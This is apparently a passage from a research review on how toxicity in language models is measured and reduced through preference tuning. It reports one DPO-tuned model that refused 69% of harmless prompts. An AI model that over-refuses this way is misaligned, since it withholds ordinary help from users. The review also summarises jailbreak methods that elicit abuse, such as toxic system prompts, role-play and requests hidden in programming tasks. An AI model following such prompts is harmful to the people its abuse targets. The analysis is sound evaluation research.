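Before tuning, 20% of replies are toxic. The classifier correctly flags 16% of all replies and wrongly flags 4%, so the measured rate also happens to be 20%. Tuning then cuts the true rate to 1%. The classifier now correctly flags 0.8% of replies and wrongly flags 4.95%, for a measured rate of 5.75%. The true rate has fallen by 95%, but the measured rate has fallen by only 71%. Only about 14% of the replies the classifier now flags are toxic, compared with 80% before tuning.

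Beyond this point, more detoxification can barely lower the measured rate. The rate can fall below 5% only if the model avoids harmless text that the classifier flags as toxic, such as text about gay people.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for ordinary text. Some of Welbl and colleagues' models had a toxicity probability of 1% on non-toxic prompts, so Perspective can't have flagged more than 1% of their continuations. But the share of flagged replies that are toxic depends on how the false-alarm rate compares with the true toxicity rate. If those rates are 0.5% and 0.1%, the share is again only about 14%.

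Rates that low are realistic for chat models. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to score 52,002 replies to everyday requests, and only 13 scored above 0.5. Some of those requests asked for insults or aggressive dialogue. Others were innocent questions about language, such as what word could replace "stupid".

False alarms can also hide a reduction's failure to carry over to adversarial prompts. Model Y, one of the three invented models compared earlier, had true reductions of 75% on ordinary prompts and 25% on adversarial ones. With the imaginary classifier that has 80% detection and 5% false alarms, the measured rate would fall from 8% to 5.75% on ordinary prompts and from 65% to 50% on adversarial ones. Those reductions, 28% and 23%, are much closer together than the true ones because false alarms make up most of what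 the classifier flags on ordinary prompts and very little of what it flags on adversarial ones.

### Toxicity without toxic words

Classifiers also miss abuse, especially when it contains no offensive words. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write replies that conveyed toxic meanings indirectly. Three people labelled each reply, and the team counted how many of the toxic ones each classifier missed. The team also ran the classifiers on older collections of toxic text.

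| Toxic text | Missed by Perspective API | Missed by OpenAI's moderation service | Missed by a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tweets | 14% | 73% | 6% |
| Implicit hate written by GPT-3 | 72% | 68% | 9% |
| Veiled replies from GPT-3.5 | 97% | 97% | 58% |

Part of this is a disagreement about what counts as toxic. One of Wen and colleagues' examples plays down the harm of child labour. It is objectionable but not rude to anyone, so a low score is defensible under Perspective's definition. Another example is a euphemistic threat to get rid of people who stand in a community's way, yet Perspective scored it below 0.06.

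Code words have a similar effect. *Toxic Bias* (2023) cites research in which familiar antisemitic codes substantially lowered the scores of hateful messages. Errors also differ between languages. The same paper finds that Perspective overrates the toxicity of German text, and Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Perspective may also miss toxicity expressed in specialist vocabulary, though the evidence is less clear. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) rewrote test prompts to fit four settings, including finance and chemical engineering. Perspective flagged fewer of the replies, and they concluded that specialist wording misleads the classifier. But the models were answering different prompts, so their replies may have been less toxic. Human ratings would have shown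 whether they were.

A classifier's misses are most misleading when its miss rate rises after tuning. Suppose a base model answers 60% of adversarial prompts with open abuse. Tuning halves the share of toxic replies to 30%, but those that remain are veiled. The table uses the same imaginary classifier as before, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection before tuning. Only its detection rate after tuning varies.

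| Prompts | Detection after tuning | True rate | True reduction | Measured rate | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 20% → 1% | 95% | 20% → 5.75% | 71% |
| Adversarial | 80% | 60% → 30% | 50% | 50% → 27.5% | 45% |
| Adversarial | 40% | 60% → 30% | 50% | 50% → 15.5% | 69% |
| Adversarial | 20% | 60% → 30% | 50% | 50% → 9.5% | 81% |

At 40% detection, the reduction seems to transfer almost completely, although the true reductions are 95% on ordinary prompts and 50% on adversarial ones. At 20%, tuning seems to work better on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. Transfer is overstated in this way only if detection drops after tuning. If the classifier had also caught only 20% of toxic replies before tuning, it would have measured a fall from 14% to 9.5%, a reduction of 32%, which would make transfer look worse than it is.

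Preference tuning could plausibly shift a model's abuse from open to veiled, because training pairs that contrast open abuse with civil replies teach it little about veiled insults. Wen and colleagues showed that a tuned model can write abuse that classifiers miss. They didn't compare it with the untuned version, so their results can't show whether tuning made such abuse more common.

Researchers who know a classifier's detection rate $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ can correct for its errors:

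$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

With the measured rate of 5.75% from the first example, this returns the true rate of 1%. But when toxicity is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 4% instead of 5%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of 2.3%. Using Jigsaw's comments among other data, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) examines the related problem of how often statistical tests give the wrong answer when they rely on imperfect judges.

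Both error rates have to be estimated from human labels, ideally on all four sets of replies. If 1% of replies are toxic, finding 50 toxic ones by random sampling means reading about 5,000. Welbl and colleagues saved effort by oversampling continuations with high Perspective scores, which works well for finding false alarms but poorly for finding abuse that the classifier scores as harmless.

### Classifiers compared with language-model judges

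Recent studies mostly favour language-model judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with those of ten language models, each tested with three prompts and four rating scales. The judges' average ratings were typically within 0.16 points of the human average, while Perspective scored 0.82 points below it and Detoxify 1.03.

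The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers because the researchers rescaled their 0-to-1 scores to the 1-to-7 scale, treating a classifier's certainty as a rating of severity. Still, the judges have a real advantage because a researcher can tell them what to rate.

When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges to rate toxicity from −3 to 3, the judges overrated it by 0.31 points on average. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the typical error from 0.21 to 0.12. Across their experiments, the choice of judge mattered more than the prompt or the scale, so switching judges partway through a study could look like a change in toxicity. Cheruvu and colleagues also found that language models outperformed the dedicated services by up to 28.4%.

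A judge's rate of agreement with human labels can mislead when few of the items are toxic. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested judges on 766 social media posts, 112 of which people had labelled toxic. A detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels 85% of the time. The study therefore relies partly on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The best judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.72. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers languages spoken in Singapore, reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judgement on 93% of 400 items. One can't tell whether that is better than a kappa of 0.72 without knowing how many of the items were toxic.

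People also disagree with each other. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), a language model's average kappa with three human raters was 0.53, and the raters' average with one another was 0.55. The sample was only 100 messages, but it suggests that a judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. Because people disagree, some replies have no agreed label against which to count an error.

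Scores from different tools can differ even more, especially if the tools measure different things. Gugg and colleagues ran the classifiers from four safety benchmarks on the same replies and found very little agreement. This is unsurprising, since the four cover toxicity, implicit hate speech, success in eliciting harmful behaviour, and refusal. A reduction on one classifier is weak evidence that another would also show a reduction.

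Most of these comparisons used sentences, posts or chat messages, and veiled replies are a harder test. The language model that missed 58% of veiled replies in Wen and colleagues' experiment dates from 2022. Newer judges probably do better, but good agreement on ordinary posts doesn't show how much better.

### When similar classifiers choose the pairs and grade the result

Classifiers often help build the preference pairs too. Cheruvu and colleagues, for example, used a toxicity classifier to find toxic replies in a training set, then ran DPO with those as the rejected replies and synthetic civil ones as the preferred. This saves a lot of labelling, but it trains the model on the classifier's mistakes.

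Suppose a user shares a poem and a model drafts two replies: "How brave of you to show this to people who can read" and "Damn, that last line is good." A classifier that reacts to swearwords might give the insult a toxicity score of 0.04 and the compliment 0.60. If the lower-scoring reply is labeled as preferred, DPO makes the insult more likely relative to the compliment. If the same classifier then grades the tuned model, the measured toxicity will drop.

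A different classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Welbl and colleagues filtered their model's output with a separate classifier, so that Perspective would not both filter and grade it. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, also used in its competitions, so the two probably make some of the same mistakes. They filtered the training text with Perspective itself, because it matched the evaluation most closely. Their human ratings are the real safeguard, because people saw an improvement too.

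Wen and colleagues' results show that a separate grader can catch toxicity missed by the classifier used in training. They trained a model to favour veiled toxicity and avoid what one classifier flagged. That classifier's miss rate rose from 64% to 90%, while the miss rate of a language-model judge not used in training rose only from 58% to 63%. Developers who tune against toxicity have the opposite aim, but if they use a classifier's score to choose the preferred replies, training can still reward toxicity that the classifier misses.

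Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found this kind of dependence throughout the field. Of those papers, 29 used Perspective to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. When Perspective both filters a model's training text and evaluates the model, the evaluation can't show what the filter wrongly removed. The survey also covers methods that used Perspective's scores as training labels and then used Perspective again to test the results.

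Toxicity classifiers also give good scores to useless replies. "I can't help with that" scores as clean because it contains nothing rude. A string of unrelated words usually does too, because it lacks the patterns that classifiers associate with abuse. If tuning made a model refuse half of all prompts at random and changed nothing else, its measured toxicity would fall by 50% on every kind of prompt. This would look like perfect transfer, even though the model's other replies would be as toxic as before.

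When a prompt demands abuse, a refusal may be what the developers want. Researchers can tell these cases apart by counting refusals separately and checking whether the remaining replies make sense. Welbl and colleagues asked raters whether continuations were grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt. The detoxified models differed from the original by no more than 4% on any of these measures, so garbled text does not explain their lower toxicity.

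### Retraining and the end of Perspective API

A fixed set of texts can appear to become less toxic if the classifier changes. Jigsaw often retrained the classifier without telling users. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after its release, the number of toxic prompts had fallen by almost half, to 11,676. Only about 5,000 full sentences scored 0.75 or more, a fifth of the original number.

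The changes to the classifier affected comparisons between models. HELM, the public benchmark, had kept each model's original scores, so models that joined at different times had been scored by different versions of the classifier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on the main toxicity measure. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of one detoxification method, published months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6%.

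Scoring the base model and the tuned model on the same day avoids mixing two versions of the classifier, but the relative reduction can still depend on the version used. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored six models and methods together, most kept their relative positions, but two shifted. Keeping old prompt labels also makes models look less toxic. Many prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 no longer do, so a study that keeps the old labels tests its models on a milder set of "toxic" prompts than the current classifier would select.

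Perspective API, the classifier behind most published results on toxicity, closes on 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to score new text with it after that. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites changes in AI capabilities and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and says it will not help users move to another service.

This often makes exact replication impossible. Repeating a preference-tuning experiment produces a slightly different model, whose replies also differ and need new scores. If another classifier shows a smaller reduction in toxicity, the original finding could be wrong, or the new classifier could simply make different errors. New attacks make the problem worse because they always produce replies that Perspective has never scored.

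Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. The release includes identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to collect from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. The scores come from one version of the classifier, not the earlier versions used in older papers.

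If a study published its models' replies from before and after tuning, anyone can score them with a new classifier and recalculate the relative reduction. This is impossible if only the original scores are available.

For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers with fixed versions. They say researchers who use a language model as a judge should report its settings and full instructions. They found no existing classifier with both fixed versions and clear documentation of what it measures and where it stops being valid. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but the model name researchers use to access it always points to the latest version, so scores could again change without notice.

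## Provocative text and other languages

To test transfer, researchers have to train a model on one kind of prompt and test it on another. *Patching LLM Like Software* draws both its preference pairs and its test prompts from the challenge subset, so its results can't show whether the change is general or specific to those prompts. Lee and colleagues instead built their pairs from Wikipedia sentences, tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), and tested it on the 1,199 web openings in the challenge subset.

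### Generating the toxic replies

GPT-2 seldom continues Wikipedia sentences with abuse, so Lee and colleagues had to force it to. They first trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on 561,808 online comments from a Jigsaw competition, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe takes GPT-2's activations, the numbers the network computes while predicting the next token, as input and estimates the probability that the text is toxic. It correctly classified about 94% of the comments that the team had held back from training.

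A method known as PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) then uses the probe during generation. Before each token, the software works out which small changes to the activations would raise the probe's estimate, makes those changes, and only then draws the token. In effect, it samples replies according to

$$p(y \mid \text{toxic}) \propto p(y)\; p(\text{toxic} \mid y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is GPT-2's usual probability for the reply $y$, which keeps the text plausible, and $p(\text{toxic} \mid y)$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that $y$ is toxic, which steers the text towards toxicity. GPT-2 generated the preferred reply without steering, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

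The two replies in a pair therefore differ in more than toxicity. One is GPT-2's most likely continuation, while the other is a random sample altered by steering. Tuning might have only taught the model to stay close to its most likely text, but a later experiment counts against this. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tuned four models on the same pairs and tested them with greedy decoding. If tuning had only made each model's most likely tokens more likely, the greedy output would have stayed the same, but its toxicity fell by about half or more.

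The scoring is harder to defend because the classifiers may miss the same kinds of toxicity as the probe. Lee and colleagues used Perspective and Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, both of which were trained, like the probe, on Jigsaw's comments.

### Results on the challenge subset

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) also ran DPO on these pairs, as a baseline for their own method, in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. The table shows average toxicity on the challenge subset in all three studies.

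| Study | Model | Classifier | Before → after DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Perspective | 0.453 → 0.208 | 54% |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Perspective | 0.513 → 0.224 | 56% |
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Perspective | 0.486 → 0.244 | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Detoxify | 0.545 → 0.210 | 61% |
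| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Detoxify | 0.488 → 0.245 | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Detoxify | 0.507 → 0.191 | 62% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Detoxify | 0.496 → 0.241 | 51% |

For Mistral-7B, an appendix to the same paper gives 0.221 after tuning, which would make the reduction 56%.

Training on preference pairs built on encyclopedia sentences thus cut toxicity by at least half on prompts very unlike encyclopedia text, in models of very different sizes. The table shows no clear trend with size, but it isn't a fair test of one because Yang and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the base model separately for each model to preserve fluency.

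GPT-2 medium appears three times. Its starting toxicity score varies by almost 0.1 between studies, which used different classifiers and may have generated text differently, but the reduction is between 54% and 61% in all three cases.

Some of the changes are small substitutions. After the prompt "Holy", untuned GPT-2's most likely next token was a swearword. Tuning moved "cow" into first place and the swearword down to fourth. After "You are such a piece of", the tuned model continued with "work" and went on to praise the person's work.

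An average score of about 0.2 is still a lot of toxicity. If harmless continuations scored 0.05 and toxic ones 0.80, Lee and colleagues' averages would mean that 54% of prompts drew a toxic continuation before tuning and 21% after it. Someone who wanted abuse from the tuned model could then expect to get some after trying about five prompts from the published list. For these measurements, none of the three teams selected prompts by how the tuned model responded. They ran all the openings, which date from 2020.

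### Is the reduction smaller on new text?

Lee and colleagues did not report toxicity on Wikipedia prompts, so their experiment lacks two of the four measurements needed to compare reductions. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues seem to report all four. In their experiment, DPO apparently reduced toxicity by a larger percentage on provocative text than on the set that provided the training pairs. GPT-2 medium's average toxicity fell from 0.281 to 0.144 on that set, a 49% reduction, compared with 56% on the challenge subset. Gemma 2B's fell from 0.208 to 0.146, a 30% reduction, compared with 50% on the challenge subset.

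But 0.281 is suspiciously high for continuations of Wikipedia sentences. For GPT-2 small, the paper splits the same set into non-toxic and toxic samples. Before tuning, that model scored about 0.046 on the non-toxic samples and 0.28 on the toxic ones. GPT-2 medium's 0.281 matches the score on the toxic samples, so the models were probably continuing text that already contained abuse from the steered replies.

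If so, both sets are provocative, and the comparison provides little evidence about ordinary prompts. It does show that the reduction carried over in full from abusive text of the kind used in training to web text from a different source. A model that had only learned to avoid the training examples would have done worse on the web text.

There was hardly any toxicity to remove on plain Wikipedia text. Perspective gives even harmless text a score slightly above zero, so 0.046 is probably close to the minimum. The team's own method cut GPT-2 small's score from 0.28 to 0.10 on the toxic samples but left it almost unchanged, at 0.045, on the non-toxic ones.

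This minimum also makes the reductions look smaller than they are, especially where toxicity starts out low. Subtracting 0.045 from every score changes GPT-2 medium's reductions to 58% on the training set and 62% on the challenge subset, only 4 percentage points apart. Gemma's become 38% and 55%. The remaining gap may exist because abusive text is harder to continue politely, which would also fit the smaller reduction that Gehman and colleagues found on toxic prompts.

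### Seventeen languages from English pairs

Li and colleagues tuned six models on Lee and colleagues' English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. The test set, RTP-LX, has about 1,000 prompts. Professional translators adapted some from RealToxicityPrompts, and the set's creators wrote others to draw out culture-specific abuse. About 40% of the prompts contain toxic words.

| Model | Weights trained | Toxicity probability, before → after | Reduction | Reduction in average toxicity |
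|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% → 3.9% | 92% | 77% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% → 6.3% | 86% | 73% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Adapter | 49.2% → 14.5% | 71% | 61% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Adapter | 55.5% → 21.4% | 61% | 57% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Adapter | 64.2% → 20.1% | 69% | 66% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | Adapter | 56.8% → 23.2% | 59% | 59% |

Every model improved a great deal, but the larger ones improved less. Li and colleagues think the most likely reason is that they trained the larger models using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Training changes only these weights, which here made up less than 2% of the total. This saves memory but can limit how much training changes the model's behavior.

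To check this, the team trained the smaller BLOOM model both fully and with adapters for the same number of steps, and the adapter version stayed more toxic. This is decent evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to adapters. The larger models trained for up to 20 passes through the data instead of 5, which may have made up for part of the disadvantage. The team did not fully train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

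The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also mattered. When Li and colleagues raised it for mGPT, toxicity fell further, but the text became somewhat less fluent. The percentages in the table therefore describe particular training runs and aren't a limit on how much DPO can reduce toxicity.

The gap between models also depends on how toxicity is measured. The reduction for mGPT is 23 percentage points larger than for Llama 3 on toxicity probability, but only 11 points larger on average toxicity.

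A reply with a lower toxicity score can still be hostile. One test prompt, used in several languages, is a death threat against gay people. Untuned mGPT continued the threat in English and Chinese. After tuning, its English continuation turned into a quotation from a press release, but the Chinese one threatened to put the targets on trial.

### The languages that improved least

Toxicity in mGPT fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues suspected that training in English reduces toxicity more in languages that the model represents similarly to English. They tested this with 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language. For each prompt in a language such as Korean, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar internal representation was its translation.

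Languages with more correct matches had larger reductions in toxicity. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 for three other models. A developer could check the matches before tuning to see in which languages English pairs are likely to reduce toxicity less.

The cause is less certain. The four weakest languages also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, and they differ from English in other ways that tend to occur together, so 17 languages are too few to separate the possible explanations.

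Perspective's errors may also explain part of the pattern. If it misses abuse in Hindi both before and after tuning, the measured reduction will be too small. But its errors can't explain the strong result in German, where it gives harmless text high scores, which would make a reduction look smaller.

Li and colleagues tested only languages that Perspective supports, all of which have at least a moderate amount of text online. Results for Hindi and Korean suggest that languages with very little text would benefit less. They also did not separately analyse how well tuning reduced culture-specific abuse. English preference pairs seem least likely to help with insults that have no English counterpart.

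### Why refusals carry over less well

Li and colleagues cite studies in which training models in English to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly even to Chinese, which has plenty of training text. They also cite mixed results for other skills. English preference data helped with summaries in other languages, but preference tuning mostly in English made models worse at answering questions in other languages.

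To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and switch to a different kind of answer, whereas to continue a text less toxically it only has to make abusive words less likely. Li and colleagues found that some internal units promote such words in several languages.

Success is also judged differently for reducing toxicity than for refusing harmful requests. Any continuation without abuse counts as an improvement in toxicity, even if it is off topic. A model that does not understand a Korean prompt may therefore score well for toxicity, but it will not reliably refuse a harmful request in Korean.

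This limits how far chatbot developers can rely on the 17-language result. Someone who asks a chatbot for an insult in Korean is making a request, not giving the model half a sentence to complete. The findings on refusal may be a better guide to that case than the findings on continuation.

### From Singlish to ToxiGen

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tuned SEA-Lion to be less toxic in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. SEA-Lion is a version of Llama 3 8B for South-East Asian languages, and it could already follow instructions before this tuning. The researchers inserted posts from local forums into 21 templates. In one template, the model has to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans, and in another it has to play a gossip who always takes a negative view.

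For toxic posts, the preferred reply was a refusal written by GPT-4o and the rejected reply was SEA-Lion's own. After training, the team tested the models on new Singlish posts and on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. From ToxiGen, the team used only the 740 statements with the clearest human ratings.

The comparison includes SFT and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from individual replies labeled good or bad. KTO could therefore also train on good answers to harmless prompts, which DPO could not use because they had no rejected counterpart.

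| Training | Toxic replies, Singlish | Toxic replies, ToxiGen | Harmless Singlish prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 6.1% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 5.5% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% |

DPO alone reduced toxic replies by 85% on Singlish and 69% on ToxiGen, but the model also refused 69% of harmless Singlish prompts. Refusing 69% of ToxiGen prompts at random would have produced the same reduction there, so these results may reflect indiscriminate refusal rather than good transfer. The high refusal rate is unsurprising because every preferred reply in the DPO training data was a refusal, and nothing in that data taught the model when to answer.

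SFT followed by KTO provides much better evidence. It reduced toxic replies by 83% on Singlish and 70% on ToxiGen, and blanket refusal can't explain this because the model refused only 1% of harmless Singlish prompts. The difference between 83% and 70% may not mean much, because Lim and colleagues scored the two sets with different classifiers.

The paper's abstract claims a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, but that figure matches the share of toxic prompts the best model refused (99.6%), not the fall in toxic replies. The model also gave toxic replies to 8.7% of toxic prompts. If both rates are right, at least 8.3% of the replies must have counted as both refusals and toxic. Many of these were probably refusals that repeated an offensive word from the post. If so, the true reduction was larger than 83%.

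The Singlish templates resemble attacks more than any other prompts in these experiments, because the team designed them to draw harmful replies from toxic posts. But the team chose the templates before tuning and used them in both training and testing, so tuning had already exposed the model to the same templates with other posts.

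## Instructions to be toxic and stock attacks

A user can ask a model for abuse directly instead of drawing it out with a provocative opening. The model's skill at following instructions then works against the reduction in toxicity. The models that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions in 2022 already had this problem.

### InstructGPT and the cost of obedience

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the model they built from it, on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They chose openings spread evenly from harmless to very toxic. They preceded each opening with an instruction to be polite and respectful, an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, or no instruction. The table gives average Perspective scores for the largest models, with one continuation per opening at temperature 0.

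| Instruction | GPT-3 | After SFT | After preference tuning (InstructGPT) | Change from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 | −16% |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 | +1% |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 | +40% |

When the prompt asked for offensive text, the tuned model was much more toxic than the untuned one. SFT on human demonstrations had slightly lowered toxicity in all three conditions, but the preference stage, PPO, then raised it by 56% in this one. The SFT model may look better here than it was, because human raters found that its continuations fitted the openings worst, and the team suspected that some were very short or garbled.

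Model size made a large but uneven difference. With the offensive instruction, toxicity hardly changed in the 1.3-billion-parameter model (0.250 to 0.263) but almost doubled in the 6-billion one (0.261 to 0.512).

The most likely explanation is that InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3. Adding the offensive instruction raised GPT-3's toxicity score by only 0.05, and adding the respectful one didn't change it. InstructGPT's score rose by 0.17 with the offensive instruction and fell by 0.04 with the respectful one. GPT-3's fairly low score under the offensive instruction therefore reflects poor instruction-following rather than restraint. Ouyang and colleagues say they prioritized helpfulness in the training data, so the comparisons would often have favored responses that did what the user asked.

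With no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, so there was no reduction to carry over, and this result is not strictly a failure of transfer. It does show that preference tuning on general data can make a model more useful to someone who wants abusive text.

### Chat models under a toxic system prompt

A year later, OpenAI's chat models did show a large reduction in toxicity on ordinary prompts. But Wang and colleagues' instruction to be toxic raised the toxicity probability on non-toxic openings from 0.3% to 100% for GPT-4 and from 1.2% to 99% for GPT-3.5.

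Wang and colleagues point out that this is worse than GPT-3, but they never gave GPT-3 the toxic instruction. Judging by the 2022 results, GPT-3 would have followed it only weakly. If so, the relative reduction on these prompts was negative, but this is a guess because the team did not measure it.

An appendix to the same paper covers several open models and shows that the collapse is common but not inevitable. The table gives expected maximum toxicity over 25 continuations.

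| Model | Non-toxic openings: ordinary → toxic system prompt | Challenge subset: ordinary → toxic system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.11 → 0.91 | 0.38 → 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 → 0.76 | 0.37 → 0.86 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.25 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.91 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.24 → 0.67 | 0.78 → 0.90 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.25 → 0.21 |

Vicuna and Alpaca are Llama models that were trained on examples of good answers to follow instructions, without preference tuning. They also complied, so preference tuning isn't necessary for this kind of compliance.

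Llama 2 Chat's toxicity hardly changed when the prompt asked for toxicity. On the challenge subset it fell slightly, probably because the request made the model refuse more often. Alami and colleagues describe how Meta had people attack the model during development and used the prompts they found for further training. This plausibly explains the difference, since the training then included requests for bad behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test the pretrained Llama 2, so nobody can calculate a relative reduction from these figures.

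More toxic prompts can sometimes make GPT-4's output less toxic. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 continue the challenge subset and kept the most toxic half-sentences as new prompts. These averaged 0.96 on Perspective's scale, compared with 0.76 for the originals. Yet with an ordinary system prompt, GPT-4's toxicity probability fell from 31% on the originals to 19% on the new prompts. The team guesses that the more blatant text triggered more refusals. GPT-3, which had no preference tuning, reached 100% on both sets. GPT-4 also reached 100% on both when the system prompt asked for toxicity.

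### Plain requests, disguises and old attacks

Asking a model directly to be toxic generally seems to work better than disguising the request. Wang and colleagues wrote 33 system prompts of four kinds: direct instructions, role-play, requests reworded as some other task, and requests for a reply in the form of a program. The direct instructions drew the most toxicity on average. The most effective prompt was a role-play, but it also contained a direct instruction. Wang and colleagues think that models find long, complicated set-ups harder to follow, which would also explain why GPT-4, the more capable model, was more toxic than GPT-3.5.

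Zhang and colleagues also found GPT-4 more toxic than GPT-3.5 when the requests were not attacks. They wrote 20 short prompts asking for an insult in some literary form, such as alliteration. GPT-4 answered all of them, with an average toxicity of 0.478. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.334, mainly because it declined about one request in seven.

However, GPT-4 refused when the researchers asked for insults aimed at an identifiable group. Its willingness to write alliterative insults with no target, which harm no one, therefore looks more like a policy than a failure of detoxification. Zhang and colleagues note that a user can easily adapt a general insult to a particular target, so the policy isn't very secure.

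GPT-4's insults also had higher average toxicity scores in German (0.602) than in English (0.406), and Zhang and colleagues advised German speakers to be careful. But when they translated the replies into English before scoring them, the averages were 0.395 and 0.387, respectively. Translation may have softened the German insults more than the English ones, but Perspective's tendency to overrate German text is a simpler explanation for most of the gap.

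In these tests, asking GPT-4 to role-play as a foul-mouthed television or film character raised the average toxicity of its insults only from 0.543 to 0.581, and randomly chosen roles lowered it to 0.387. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which some personas made ChatGPT's replies up to six times as toxic. That research used different roles, prompts and model versions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results is due to changes OpenAI made.

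Stock attacks seem to become less effective over time. Zhang and colleagues tried a published attack that hid a hateful request inside a programming exercise. GPT-4's response spelled out the hidden request and refused it. Newer attack templates circulating online still worked, and one made the model swear at the user in reply to a harmless prompt about financial advice. The researchers expected that developers could easily block these too. A test built on a fixed list of attacks therefore gets easier to pass as developers learn what is on the list.

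### Two studies with opposite results

Testing transfer properly requires giving the same model the toxic instruction before and after tuning. Two studies did this with the prompt sets Wang and colleagues had used, and got opposite results.

| | Alami and colleagues | Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Falcon 11B, already trained to follow instructions | Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama 7B, pretrained only |
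| Preference pairs | 47,077, a safer and a less safe reply | About 100,000, a better and a worse reply overall |
| Training | Eleven preference-tuning methods, including DPO | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Toxic instruction | Wang and colleagues' test | A shorter, milder version |
| Samples per prompt | 25 | 5 |
| Toxicity under the instruction | Fell sharply | No clear change |

Alami and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.88 for untuned Falcon on non-toxic openings with the toxic instruction. Tuning with either of the two best methods lowered this to 0.25 or less, a reduction of at least 72%. Across the prompt sets, average toxicity under the instruction reached 0.6 or more before tuning and was 0.07 or less after tuning with these two methods. With an ordinary system prompt, the same two tuned models averaged 0.05 or less on toxic and provocative prompts. Perspective gives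 harmless text similar scores, so by this measure almost no toxicity remained in either condition.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju ran their models on non-toxic openings and on the challenge subset, each with an ordinary and a toxic system prompt. In all four settings, the net change in toxicity was mostly within the margin of error.

Their preference pairs are the best explanation. The preferred replies were only slightly less toxic on average than the rejected ones (0.13 versus 0.18). Only 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones were toxic, so at least 85% of the pairs contained no toxic reply, and most of the training had nothing to do with toxicity. PPO probably received an even weaker signal, because it learned from a reward model that agreed with human choices on only 69% of new pairs.

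Pretrained models may follow an instruction to be toxic only weakly, which would leave tuning with little toxicity to reduce. That could explain the result with such instructions, but not the result on the challenge subset with an ordinary system prompt, where pretrained models produce plenty of toxic text. Yang and colleagues also started with pretrained models, of up to 8 billion parameters, and cut toxicity on that subset by half or more. Each of their training pairs contrasted a toxic reply with an ordinary one.

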